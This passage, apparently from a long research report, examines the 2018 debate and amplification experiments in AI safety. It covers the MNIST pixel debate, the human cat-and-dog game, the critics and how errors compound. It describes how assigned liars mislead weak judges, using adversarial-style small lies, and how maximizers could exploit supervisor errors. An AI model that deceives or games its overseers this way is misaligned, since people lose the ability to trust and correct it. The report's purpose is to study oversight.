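That proves only that moving second is at least as good. The gap could be as large as it is because the last mover has the easiest search. Kovařík repeated the digit game in 2019 as part of work on training a classifier through debate, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes briefly. With weak search, the second player had a very large advantage, most of which disappeared as the number of rollouts grew. Kovařík suspected that the second player had an easier task because it looked fewer moves ahead. However, the strongest searches in that rerun covered only 100 images, and the 2018 gaps of 14 and 17 points come from searches with 10,000 rollouts per move. The published results don't show how much of those gaps would remain under perfect play.

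The digit experiment accounts for the effect of turn order by averaging results over both orders. For debate in general, Irving and colleagues suggest letting both agents speak at the same time, or holding two debates with the order reversed and asking the judge who did better overall. They also mention a handicap like the one in Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points to offset the first player's advantage.

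### Why 8 and 9 make good lies

When the judge sees random pixels, its mistakes have no obvious pattern, but the false claims that win debates are concentrated on 8 and 9. It is particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The paper prints twelve sample games that the honest player loses, and in six of them the liar claims an 8 or a 9.

The likely reason is the rule that debaters may reveal only nonzero pixels. On a digital clock, an 8 lights up all seven segments, so no lit segment can prove that a digit isn't an 8. A 9 lights up every segment except the one at the lower left, so it includes every segment lit in a 1, 3, 4, 5 or 7. Handwriting is less regular, but the problem is similar. A 5 differs from an 8 mostly in lacking some of its ink, and the honest player can't show that the ink is missing.

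Irving and colleagues point out that an honest debater could refute an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white. The paper calls the pattern "likely an artifact" of the rule, while the announcement says only that it may be one. Neither reports a game in which debaters could reveal black pixels. Allowing them would probably help the honest player against these two lies, but the liar could also use them, for example by revealing a gap in a carelessly written 8.

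### What the headline figures compare

The paper's abstract describes the agents as boosting the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda published in November 2018, also described the result as a boost in the classifier's accuracy, and called it promising while asking for more research. But the two figures measure different things. The 59.4% is how often the judge picks the right digit out of ten when it sees six random pixels. The 88.9% is how often a player who has been told the right digit wins all nine of a set of separate games, one against each wrong digit, in which the judge only has to choose between two digits.

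The change from ten options to two doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the honest player has to win against all nine possible lies. If the judge flipped a coin in each game, the honest player would win half the games on average, but would win all nine for only one image in 512.

The two figures are more alike than they look, because both measure how often the truth can defeat all nine rivals. For any one set of pixels, the true digit has the highest score exactly when it outscores each of the nine others. The 59.4% is therefore also the rate at which the truth would beat every lie if the same six random pixels were used in all nine games.

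Besides who picks the pixels, the two tests differ in that a judge naming a digit from random pixels sees only one set of six, while in the debates each lie gets its own game with its own six pixels. The honest player can therefore tailor its evidence to the lie. Suppose the visible pixels of a 5 lead the judge to score 3 highest, then 5, then 6. A judge free to name any digit would wrongly say 3, but if the liar has claimed 6, the honest player wins because 5 scores higher than 6. The honest player must still win the game in which the liar claims 3, but it can pick different pixels there to rule out a 3.

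The results without precommitment make a cleaner comparison. There the judge chooses among all ten digits from a single set of pixels, exactly as it does in the random-pixel test, and only the selection of the pixels changes. On that basis debate raises accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. Those gains of 15.0 and 11.5 points are real, but far smaller than the headline gains of 29.5 and 37.0. (Neither comparison includes consultancy, where a single agent picks all the pixels unopposed, which a 2026 rerun, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, added.)

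Debate is meant to produce agents whose opening answers a user can trust. For that purpose, whether an agent gains anything by naming the wrong digit matters more than whether the judge could name the digit unprompted. The win rate with precommitment comes closer to measuring this, so it may be more relevant than the cleaner comparison. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described the result by its win rate, saying that the honest agent won most of the games, and far more often than the judge identified the digit correctly from random pixels.

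The experimenters decided in advance which agent would lie, so the honest agent's wins don't directly show that an agent would choose to be honest. In the full proposal, both agents choose their answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues argue that if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. This argument holds for each image on which the correct digit beats all nine wrong ones, because an agent free to choose its digit could do no better than to name the correct one.

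On the other 11% or so, at least one lie beats the truth, but the agents might not settle on it. An 8 might beat the true 5, a 3 might beat the 8, and the 5 might beat the 3, so that each answer loses to another. Kovařík therefore warned that the honest player's win rate doesn't estimate how often agents free to pick any answer would choose the truth. It is better understood as a minimum, and only a rough one because it averages two orders of play and depends on an imperfect search.

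The 2018 experiment did not use its debates to train anything. The following year, Kovařík used debates to train a network that saw whole digits but never received their correct labels. The network proposed a label, a debate tested it against a liar who had not committed to a label in advance, and the network learned from the proposed label only if that label won. Training was stable, and the network's final accuracy was higher than the honest player's win rate in the debates it learned from, probably because some of the errors canceled out. But the debaters used only 100 rollouts per move, and Kovařík noted that this gave about the same performance as training on debates with randomly chosen pixels.

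## People debating whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog

In the digit experiment, programs played all three roles without using words. Irving and colleagues designed a second game to test debate with people and ordinary language. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it decides which animal it shows. One debater argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. Irving and colleagues recommend choosing the liar at random, because both debaters might otherwise prefer to tell the truth.

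In May 2018, OpenAI released a prototype website where any two people could play the debaters while a third judged, as MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* explained. The photographs came from a Flickr image search, according to the notes to the site's published code, OpenAI's *Single pixel debate game*. The debaters speak or type messages to the judge. They can also draw rectangles on the photograph, and the judge sees these rectangles on a blank background. Anything the debaters say or draw may be a lie. Each debater may also reveal one pixel in its true color during the game, and these pixels are the only guaranteed evidence.

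### Why one pixel might be enough

A photograph may have a million pixels, but the judge sees at most two. Irving and colleagues argue that this limit is "not serious" because a debater can use an unrevealed pixel as a threat.

Suppose Alice says a certain pixel is green. If she is lying, Bob can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted she is right. Alice has told the judge the pixel's color without using up her own reveal, and she can go on to the next pixel. In principle she could describe the whole photograph this way. The remaining limits are the length of the debate and how much of it the judge can follow.

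The same reasoning covers some claims about larger areas. If Alice falsely claims that "this rectangle is entirely green", Bob can refute her by revealing one pixel in it that is another color. An edge is a difference between neighboring pixels, so Alice can describe it by naming the color on each side. If her description is false, at least one of the two colors is wrong, and Bob can reveal that pixel. These refutations work only if the judge treats a single exposed lie as decisive and the claims are exact enough for a single pixel to contradict.

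Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says that its center is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the thin rectangle, where there is no green. Bob has to explain this away or make a false claim about a color. The debate continues until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob has no plausible reply left. Alice then reveals the pixel and wins.

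At first, Alice and Bob agree that the spot is green and disagree only about what it is, so revealing the green pixel would not have settled the dispute. Alice makes progress by finding something that Bob's explanation implies about the color of another part of the photograph.

The announcement includes a sample game in which nobody needs to reveal a pixel. Red correctly says that the photograph shows a dog and points out a long, floppy ear. Blue draws a pointed cat's ear over part of it. Red objects that this would put the head where there are only bricks, and Blue says that the animal is behind the bricks. Red replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cross in front of the animal, but that the area is all one color, and Blue resigns.

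### How often the honest side won

The paper reports that people at OpenAI played the game informally and that the honest debater usually won. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" among players who knew the game. They don't report the number of games, players or wins, and they left formal experiments to future work. In March 2019, Irving told the Future of Life Institute that OpenAI had held only "a very small, informal number" of debates in which people played all three roles. Controlled studies with human judges came later. Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, discussed how people had behaved under various debate rules in an interview with Filan (2021).

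Even a careful count of wins would have been hard to interpret, because lying in this game is harder for a human for reasons that have little to do with argument. An honest debater can look at the photograph and describe it, while a liar has to invent an animal and keep every detail consistent. Irving and colleagues explain that the OpenAI players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar.

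In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe how the judge can ruin the game by asking each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the image as possible. The honest player can do this easily, while the liar may struggle to lie fluently at that speed. An AI system might not have this trouble, so Irving and Askell say it is hard to know whether the honest side's success is a real result or an artifact of using people. They call such giveaways "tells" and include tone of voice and eye contact among them. Showing the judge a finished transcript would remove some of them.

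If most people are inexperienced liars, honesty may win among randomly chosen players but lose once some of them get good at lying with practice. Debate is meant to reward honesty when both sides play as well as they can, so an experiment would have to train its debaters before it could test the judges.

### What happened in one player's games

A player who writes online as Vaniver described several games in May 2018, and Shah (2018) summarized his account the following week in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*. Vaniver won often and thought that knowing a lot about cats and dogs had helped. In one game he was honestly arguing for a cat, which was a tortoiseshell. Dogs don't have this mottled coat, although some dogs' brindle coats may look similar to a beginner. He identified the colored patches and told the judge that the combination meant a cat.

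This worked, but it worried him. A judge who knew nothing about coats would have had to trust the rule, and a confident liar could have made up a similar one. Revealing a pixel exposes a lie about a color, but not about which animals have that color. In another game Vaniver was the judge, and both debaters agreed on a coat that only dogs have. The debater arguing for a cat presumably didn't know this, or would have disputed the colors.

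Single pixels were most useful for the shape of the pupils. A debater arguing for a cat draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil, and one arguing for a dog draws a square box. Some pixels are inside the square but outside the narrow box. If the pupil is round, many of those pixels are black, and if it is a slit, they have the color of the iris. Either debater can settle the matter by revealing one. (This fails when a cat's pupils have opened wide in dim light.)

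Whiskers were much harder. They are good evidence for a cat, but a pale pixel could just as well be white fur or light reflecting off dark fur. To show a whisker with rectangles, a debater would need many small ones in a line. The one-pixel argument allows for this, because an honest debater can list the color of every pixel along the whisker and on both sides of it, and the liar won't find a false entry to expose. But the judge then has to turn a long list of colors into a picture, so the limit becomes the judge's time and patience rather than the number of pixels.

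Vaniver's group also noticed that the honest player had an advantage in speed. When everyone could talk quickly, the honest player named the eyes, nose, mouth, ears and paws at once, while the liar had to consider whether each lie would be easy to expose and whether each true statement would reveal the real animal. A liar could prepare by imagining a complete fake photograph, but the planning time at the start wasn't quite long enough. Vaniver suggested giving the liar a real photograph of the other animal, chosen to look as much like the hidden one as possible. That would remove much of the liar's handicap, which is one reason to distrust a win by the honest player.

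### Disputes about color and disputes about meaning

Debaters can dispute a fact, such as the color of a pixel, or they can agree on the color and dispute an inference, such as what the color is evidence of. Revealing the pixel settles only the dispute about its color.

Vaniver's example is a photograph of a dark cat. The honest debater says where the nose is. The liar calls a patch on the animal's chest the nose and says the photograph shows a chocolate Labrador. Both debaters truthfully say that the two patches are dark, and Vaniver could not think of a pixel that would show which one was the nose.

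A commenter cited the paper's argument that one pixel is as good as many. Vaniver answered that this works for large lies but not necessarily for small ones. A liar can call a light gray pixel medium gray. The honest debater could reveal the pixel, but a judge who sees one gray pixel with nothing around it may not regard the description as a lie, and the honest debater would have no reveal left to expose a bigger lie.

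Something similar happened in one of the games. A debater revealed the true color of a dark gray pixel but lied in calling it part of the pupil. Its brightness was about 64 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The opponent then revealed an adjacent pixel with a brightness of about 8, which made the first look too light to belong to a pupil.

Vaniver also described a more systematic form of the small lie, borrowed from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly so that a program misclassifies them. Write $x_i$ for the true brightness of pixel $i$ and $x'_i$ for its brightness in a fake picture that the liar describes instead. The liar looks for a fake that passes as a dog and keeps the largest difference,

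$$\max_i |x_i-x'_i|,$$

as small as possible. The liar can then give exact values for every pixel, and no single one will be far from the truth.

The commenter proposed banning vague words. Debaters would have to give exact color values, and the judge would rule against anyone who offered subjective impressions. An honest debater could then list many true values. Even if this proved nothing, it would make honesty win more often, which would be enough for training to favor it. Vaniver agreed that honesty should win if both sides described their whole picture and each chose one pixel of the other's to check. But this assumes that long descriptions don't burden the judge, whereas debate is meant to save the judge's time. Debaters save time by using summaries such as "pointed ears", which a liar can also use to mislead. Adversarial examples are probably a greater threat to a machine judge, since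 the small changes that fool a program often leave a picture looking the same to a person.

The commenter gave a weaker answer for disputes over inferences, saying that the judge needs enough expertise to assess the inference and that an honest debater could sometimes supply that expertise, for example by pointing to the right section of a textbook. The commenter had no solution for the remaining cases. Irving and colleagues similarly concede in the paper that a debater who relies on an unfamiliar method of reasoning must first convince the judge that it is sound, "which might prove to be impossible."

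Vaniver expected such cases to be common outside the game. Suppose two AI advisers disagree about a drug. One says it lengthens life by clearing out aged cells, and the other says the sudden mass of dead cells shortens life. They may agree on every measurement. The judge then needs both a checkable fact and a rule, accepted by both advisers, for what that fact would mean.

### Several weak clues at once

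A dishonest debater can also make five arguments for a dog. Vaniver worried that the honest debater might be able to disprove only one of them, and that doing so would use up a pixel that could have shown the shape of the pupils.

Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, this would be enough to win, because a debater only has to show that any one of the opponent's points is false or misleading, even if the others stand. They admit that judges may find this unnatural and keep believing a more convincing point that nobody has refuted.

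The rule can also put honest debaters at a disadvantage, because their case may rest on several uncertain clues. Ear shape, coat and nose might together make a cat very likely, although any one of them could mislead. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater has overstated it. In an online discussion with Irving and colleagues, a reader objected that even an honest and well-calibrated debater will be too confident about some points and not confident enough about others, and that the opponent can pick out the overconfident ones. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this.

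One game at Vaniver's office used a drawing that could have been either animal. One debater sincerely thought it was a cat and the other thought it was a dog, but both believed they had been assigned to lie, so each argued for the other animal. They had no reason to disagree about any single pixel, because the drawing mixed features of both animals. The pupils were huge and round like a dog's, the nose was pink and triangular like a cat's, and the doglike fur might only have been wet.

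The commenter thought that debaters in such cases should give probabilities, but couldn't tell from the paper what a debate about probabilities would look like. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Debaters can't admit ignorance in the cat and dog game, because the rules require one to say "cat" and the other "dog".

Playing the game made Vaniver more optimistic about debate than he had been after reading a draft of the paper. He still expected debate to play only a small part in making AI safe, and he thought training AI systems to persuade people was dangerous, though somewhat less so when an opponent argues back. His main worry was that the game works because it is a toy. Debate could be much less effective when there is real uncertainty or when the debaters use different concepts from the judge, and people would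 need it most in those cases.

### Debates between experts

Irving and Askell express similar reservations in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They say the photograph game meets most of their conditions for a good experiment, but is unrealistic, doesn't test human biases, and lets the judge force the debaters to give away who is lying. They proposed moving on to debates in which two experts argue before a layperson, and had already tried a few on theoretical computer science.

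In the first debate described, the lay judge sided with the dishonest debater. Irving, the honest debater, told the Future of Life Institute that the judge had understandably misread his framing of the question. The judge said little, so nobody corrected the mistake, and the honest side's case seemed harder to make than it was.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer could solve a famously hard type of logic puzzle. The liar claimed to have a fast method, and the honest debater pressed for details until the liar described one exact step, which took a small amount from one amplitude and added it to another. Amplitudes are numbers whose squares give the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest one chose a sentence saying that these probabilities must add up to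 1.

The liar's step breaks the rule that the squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1. For example, amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the larger amplitude to the smaller makes both 0.7, and their squares add up to only 0.98. The quotation serves the same purpose as the revealed pixel, but the judge also has to follow the arithmetic that connects it to the lie.

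The first judge and several others who read the transcript afterward all identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell offer the transcript only as an illustration and say it isn't real data. Irving saw a risk in letting the judge speak, because whatever helps an honest debater correct a misunderstanding can help a liar exploit one. He still thought experimenters should tell the debaters as much as possible about the judge, and then check whether honesty still wins.

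## The case for the experiments and the case against

Critics of the 2018 experiments dispute what follows from the results, not the results themselves. What follows depends on which of several claims the experiments are supposed to support.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

- The method can work at least once. A single success is enough to show this.
- It works for the reason its inventors gave. To show this, an experimenter has to remove the supposed cause and check that the success goes away.
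- It keeps working as the task grows, or as the supervisor falls further behind the model. This takes a series of tests, each harder than the last.
- It will work on real tasks. This takes real tasks.

Evidence about why a method works may not be evidence about whether it will work at a larger size or on real tasks. A method might work for the reason given and still fail at twice the size, or it might succeed on real tasks for a reason nobody had thought of.

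Both teams showed that their method can work at least once, but they showed less about why. Irving and colleagues removed one supposed cause, precommitment, and the honest player's win rate fell. They did not remove the opponent, as the 2026 rerun later did. Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with training on correct answers. This comparison shows how much worse amplification does without those answers, but it can't show which part of amplification is responsible for its success.

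### What "scalable" can mean

OpenAI said it was presenting amplification at an early stage because the method "could prove to be a scalable approach to AI safety." A method can scale to larger problems, weaker judges, stronger agents or messier questions, and the experiments varied only some of these.

| Direction | Amplification on algorithmic tasks | Debate over digits |
|---|---|---|
| Larger problems | Sizes from 8 to 64; five levels of splitting for permutation powers | Always 28 by 28 pixels |
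| Weaker judges or supervisors | One H per task, which never makes a mistake | Four or six visible pixels |
| Stronger agents | One network design, though X improves during training | Always 10,000 rollouts per move |
| Messier questions | Always one exact answer | Always one correct digit |

Success in one direction is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, debate might still work with a weaker judge but fail with a stronger liar. Irving and colleagues warn that the two debaters need roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other can't refute. In the digit game both sides used the same search, so this problem could not arise.

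The directions can also interact. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The larger problem makes the judge weaker in practice, though the judge is as intelligent as before.

"AI safety via debate" suggests that there is a threshold of judging ability. Above it, only the ability of the AI systems would limit debate in practice, and below it debate might fail. The paper leaves open which side people are on. If there is a threshold, debate could work well with one judge and fail with a slightly weaker one.

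### The case for the experiments

The best argument for the amplification experiment is that it could have failed, because X learns from answers that it helped to produce. In permutation powering, the lookups and H's rules allow only one consistent set of answers, so a perfect learner would reach that set, but a neural network might not.

Christiano and colleagues note that amplification resembles Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that also trains on targets computed from its own current estimates. Q-learning converges to the right values if it stores each estimate in a separate table entry and tries every action often enough, but its estimates can diverge from them when a neural network replaces the table. X could have failed in the same way, but it learned all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues conclude that amplification can be "stable and efficient" without an external objective.

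Amplification also needed far fewer calls to H than ordinary training needed correct answers. If models generally need far fewer examples to learn to split questions than to learn to answer them, a shortage of expert time would not necessarily rule out the method.

The digit game's main strength is that it gave the liar a lot of help. The liar could test its moves on the real judge and was counted as the winner if any of its nine possible lies succeeded, yet with precommitment the honest player still won on 85% to 89% of images. The liar should therefore have exposed any weakness in the judge that was easy to exploit.

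The large effect of precommitment also fits the theory of why short debates can work, which relies on debaters having to stick to their answers.

The amplification experiment trained a model but had nobody trying to mislead the supervisor, while the digit game had a liar but no training. Irving and colleagues worry that two agents in training might both become honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. The digit game couldn't reveal such a cycle. Training was stable in the amplification experiment, but that is only weak reassurance because its models cooperate.

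### What the authors claimed

*AI safety via debate* says "we have demonstrated only a basic experiment for MNIST images" and that learning whether debate works with human judges will take significant research. It adds that a reader could believe debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

Christiano and colleagues say their results offer hope for tasks without a usable objective, "as long as humans are able to decompose a task into simpler pieces." They leave a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work.

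They think such a demonstration is likely to succeed, but their reasons don't come from the experiments. Human organizations often outperform individuals, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to divide among people working at once. They also have no conflicting interests, because each is trained only to solve the problem it receives. This is an argument by analogy, and the results on the five puzzles are not evidence for or against it.

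The 2018 papers claimed that amplification and debate could work at least once, offered some evidence about why, and expressed the hope that they would work on real tasks. Neither paper claimed to have proved that they would, so it is fairer to ask whether the experiments gave anyone a reason to share that hope than to fault the papers for lacking proof.

### What critics and reviewers have said

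*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) places both 2018 papers in a body of work "restricted to primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems." It also credits that work with directly confronting the core challenge of how a weak supervisor can control a much smarter model. Studies of people supervising current models, it says, were more realistic but avoided that challenge.

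CeSIA's *Weak-to-Strong (W2S)*, a chapter in an online AI safety textbook, reports a harsher version of the criticism: that debate and amplification mainly deal with toy problems and don't address the core challenge. Burns and colleagues are fairer. Both 2018 papers are about supervisors who can't do the task themselves, though the experiments only imitate that situation.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the Burns paper, proposed a more specific standard in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). He said that a good test of supervision needs a real-world task that is too hard for people to judge unaided but has a known right answer. These requirements are hard to meet together, because usually nobody knows the right answer to a real task that is too hard to judge.

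Leike recommended another researcher's solution, which is to plant a subtle flaw in a real answer from an AI system. Some people then look for the flaw with AI help, and others look without it. The experimenter knows where the flaw is and can compare the two groups to see how much the help matters. An audience member objected that people or models might learn to recognize tampering without understanding what was wrong with the answer. Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent.

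Leike did not discuss the 2018 experiments, but this standard can be applied to them. Their tasks have known right answers, and none comes from the real world. The difficulty is artificial, since anyone who saw the whole digit could read it and an ordinary program can solve each puzzle. In 2018, however, no language model could argue a real question well enough for the kind of test Leike wanted.

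Shah relayed a worry from Vaniver, who had played the cat and dog game, that it works because it is a toy, but Shah did not judge the digit experiment. Shah's later survey, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, says only that researchers had tested debate on MNIST, on a similar collection of clothing images and on question answering.

Debate and amplification both assume that a large enough tree of people, each doing a small piece of work, could perform any task. The survey calls this an open question. Because both methods aim at the answer such a tree would give, according to the survey, either both will probably work or neither will. No people took part in the 2018 trees, so the experiments couldn't help settle whether the assumption is true.

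### Was success likely from the start?

None of these critics discusses the designs in detail, so the objections in the rest of this section are this report's own inferences from the designs.

The amplification experiments removed most of the ways the method could fail. H always split questions correctly, every lookup returned the truth, and X got practice on all the subquestions it would need. Ordinary training on correct answers showed that the network could learn the tasks. The remaining risk was that training would be unstable, which was a real risk but only one of many that a practical version would face.

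Christiano and colleagues point out another simplification. X learned by copying the amplified system's answers, but in many important applications they expect to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximize it. X might then find answers that score well without being good. Amplification is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but the five tasks give no evidence about it.

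Under perfect play in the digit game, neither precommitment nor moving second can hurt the honest player. This follows from logic alone, so the experiment could show only how large these effects were.

But the honest player was not guaranteed to succeed. In the version hardest for it, its success rate was less than three points above the judge's accuracy on random pixels, and a slightly better liar would have erased that margin.

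It is hard to see how either experiment could have refuted the hope that these methods would work on real tasks. If the honest player had lost, a supporter of debate could have said that a judge with six pixels was too weak for debate to work. If amplification had been unstable, a supporter could have blamed the network or the training settings. Both excuses would have been reasonable because the experiments were so different from real tasks.

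Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Let $R$ mean that the method works on real tasks and $S$ that the toy experiment succeeds. Then

$$\frac{P(R\mid S)}{P(\text{not }R\mid S)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(S\mid\text{not }R)}.$$

Suppose someone gives $R$ a 50% probability before seeing the result of the toy test. They expect a method that works on real tasks to pass the test 95% of the time, and a method that doesn't to pass 85% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they describe an easy test. Success raises the probability of $R$ to only about 53%, while failure would have lowered it to 25%.

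On these assumptions, the experiments were worth running mainly because a failure would have exposed a bad idea early and with little effort. Success was only weak evidence that the idea was good.

### Two judges don't make a trend

The gain from debate was larger for the weaker judge. With precommitment, it was 37.0 points with four pixels and 29.5 with six. The data can't support the conclusion that debate helps most when the judge is weakest, which is what debate's supporters would want.

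For one thing, the weaker judge had more room to improve. Burns and colleagues deal with this problem in their own work by measuring what fraction of a performance gap a method closes:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak performance}}{\text{best possible}-\text{weak performance}}.$$

If the best possible result is 100%, debate with precommitment recovers 71% of the gap with four pixels and 73% with six, so the apparent advantage for the weaker judge disappears. Without precommitment, debate recovers 22% with four pixels and 37% with six, so it does better with the stronger judge.

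Changing the number of pixels changes both how much of the image the judge sees and how long the debate lasts. With six pixels each debater has three moves, and with four it has two. A difference between the results could come from either change.

The gain from debate can't keep growing as the judge sees fewer pixels. If the judge saw none, it would give the same ten scores for every image. The correct digit would then win only when it happened to be the digit the judge scored highest, with or without a debate, so the gain would be zero. The gain would also be zero if the judge saw every nonzero pixel, because the debaters would have nothing to choose. It therefore has to rise and then fall somewhere in between. Two measurements can't show where it starts to fall, which anyone relying on a weak judge would need to know.

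The amplification results cover more steps, but only within a fairly narrow range. Suppose X gets 99.9% of squares and cubes right, each deeper level needs two correct answers from the level above, and training never repairs an error. Accuracy on powers from 32 to 63, the deepest level in the experiment, would still be about 98%. Six levels deeper, it would be about 36%. This calculation is pessimistic because supervised learning can smooth out random errors, but it shows how a problem barely visible over five levels could make a deeper tree unreliable.

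Burns and colleagues show that a single series of experiments can mislead. They trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, using models whose computing budgets differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. They then measured how much of the gap the students recovered between the supervisor's performance and what the students achieved when trained on correct labels. On standard language tasks, larger students recovered more of the gap. On chess puzzles, larger students with the same supervisor recovered less. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remarked that someone who saw only the language results "would think it would work a lot better."

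### Results that carry over and results that don't

Leike's 2024 talk also describes two later experiments that show how hard it is to predict whether a result will carry over to people.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to solve grade-school math problems so that a small model could check its solutions, while another model tried to get wrong solutions past the same checker. People given 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately as training went on. Leike had not expected a result from such small models and easy problems to carry over to people.

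In the other, researchers trained a model to find bugs in code, and it got better at finding bugs that people had planted. They then tested whether its criticisms helped people tell correct programs from faulty ones. People did somewhat better on average with the criticisms, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

These studies tested neither amplification nor a full debate, so they don't settle whether the 2018 methods would carry over. They are evidence against dismissing every small experiment that uses a machine judge, and equally against assuming that a method that works on artificial errors will help people with real ones.

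For debate, the claim about real tasks was still open in 2025. That year, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Irving and three co-authors, described the value of debate and the further research a safety argument would need. A summary from the British government's AI Security Institute lists three missing pieces: assurance that training explores enough of the possible strategies, good input from people, and an answer to obfuscated arguments, in which a flaw lies somewhere in a long chain of reasoning but the honest debater can't find it. The digit game has no counterpart to an obfuscated argument, because each piece of evidence is a single pixel that the judge sees directly.

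The 2018 experiments provide more evidence than an easy test would only if their stand-ins represent the real problem well. Supporters and critics can disagree about whether the hand-written decompositions removed the hard part of amplification, whether competition between the debaters caused the gain in the digit game, and whether a judge who sees less can stand in for one who understands less.

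## Did the hand-written decompositions remove the hard part?

In the amplification experiment, the researchers wrote H's rules for splitting questions in advance, with one short program per puzzle. A skeptic could say that splitting the questions was the hard part and the rest was ordinary machine learning. Christiano and colleagues partly agree, writing that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks." They still think people probably can decompose such tasks, because the subanswers only have to help a little.

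Amplification requires someone who can find useful subquestions and a model that can learn from the combined answers without its mistakes accumulating. The puzzles tested whether a model could learn this way under easy conditions, but not whether anyone could find useful subquestions, because the decompositions were hand-written.

### What the simplifications left out

The hand-written H is one of four simplifications that Christiano and colleagues list. It leaves untested whether people can split a real task and, if they can, whether H′ can learn how they do it. In permutation powering, H′ had to learn one rule for even powers and one for odd powers, and 7,000 calls to H were enough. Transport planners don't work by two rules, and two planners given the same question would probably ask different sub-questions.

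A program can also compute the puzzles' answers. X never trained on those answers, but the researchers could use them to see when a run had failed, then change the settings and try again. On a task that nobody can check, a failed run might look like a successful one, because the only score that training produces is X's agreement with its own teacher.

The experiments also simplified training by having X imitate answers instead of maximizing a learned reward. Maximizing makes rare flaws in the supervisor much more dangerous. If the supervisor misjudges one answer in a thousand, an imitator will learn roughly that share of bad answers. A maximizer may exploit such errors on every question, because answers that the supervisor overrates get high scores.

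The remaining simplification is the choice of training questions. The mix has to cover H's subquestions, as it did in the puzzles, and it also determines how X uses its limited capacity. In a realistic case, the system's designer would start with the questions people care about and would have to add the rest. The designer could collect subquestions from H's transcripts during training, but then the mix would keep changing while X learns from it.

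### A transit system, split by hand

The paper's one worked example of a real task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. H could ask which design is more useful and which costs more, and could have copies of X search each design for risks.

Usefulness splits into the needs of particular routes and groups of riders, a forecast of capacity and use, and general performance, such as delays and average speeds. Cost splits into construction, maintenance, side effects such as disruption, and a decision about how to weigh immediate costs against later ones. That decision splits further into interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and how much people prefer to have things sooner.

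This is a sensible outline, but unlike permutation powering, which breaks down to a fact that H can look up, the transit tree breaks down to jobs like identifying the social consequences of the system, which nobody can look up.

The branches also depend on one another. Ridership depends on reliability, reliability depends on maintenance, and the cost of maintenance depends on ridership. A copy of X that forecasts ridership without knowing the maintenance budget has to guess. H can address this by including one answer in the next subquestion, but H has to notice the connection first.

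Christiano and colleagues do not break the search for risks down into subquestions. It may be the hardest branch to break down, because a list of places to look is only as good as its writer's idea of what could go wrong.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" argues that even a poor split of a question can help. A copy of X, the model being trained, should do better when it sees the subanswers than when it doesn't, and X can train on the difference. The argument is good for one round of training, but to get far beyond its starting point, X must also keep most of each gain when it learns to imitate the amplified system, and the gains must not fade. If every round made X 10% better, 25 rounds would make it nearly eleven times as good. If the first round added 10% and each later gain were half the one before, X would never get more than about 21% better. The puzzles can't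 distinguish these cases, because H's hand-written rules work equally well at every depth.

### How errors compound

Even a perfect way of splitting questions can give bad results if the subanswers are unreliable. Suppose X answers questions at the shallowest level correctly with probability $p$, each deeper level needs two correct answers from the level above, and nothing corrects mistakes. After $d$ further levels, the probability of a correct answer is

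$$p_d = p^{2^d}.$$

If $p$ is 99%, accuracy at the next four levels is about 98%, 96%, 92% and 85%. Four doublings lead from squares and cubes to the powers from 32 to 63, which are the deepest questions in the 2018 experiment. These figures count only inherited errors. If X also gets 1% wrong at every level through imperfect imitation, accuracy at the deepest level falls to about 73%.

But X doesn't have to repeat its teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher gets 5% of cubes wrong and picks each wrong answer at random from the other 63 elements. For any given question, the teacher then has a 95% chance of giving the right answer and a less than 0.1% chance of giving each wrong one. If X learns these probabilities and gives the most likely answer, it will be right. This would work even if the teacher were usually wrong, as long as it gave the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

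X could spoil this by memorizing individual bad examples. It had little chance to memorize them in the 2018 setup, because the system kept drawing new permutations and discarded each example after about ten uses.

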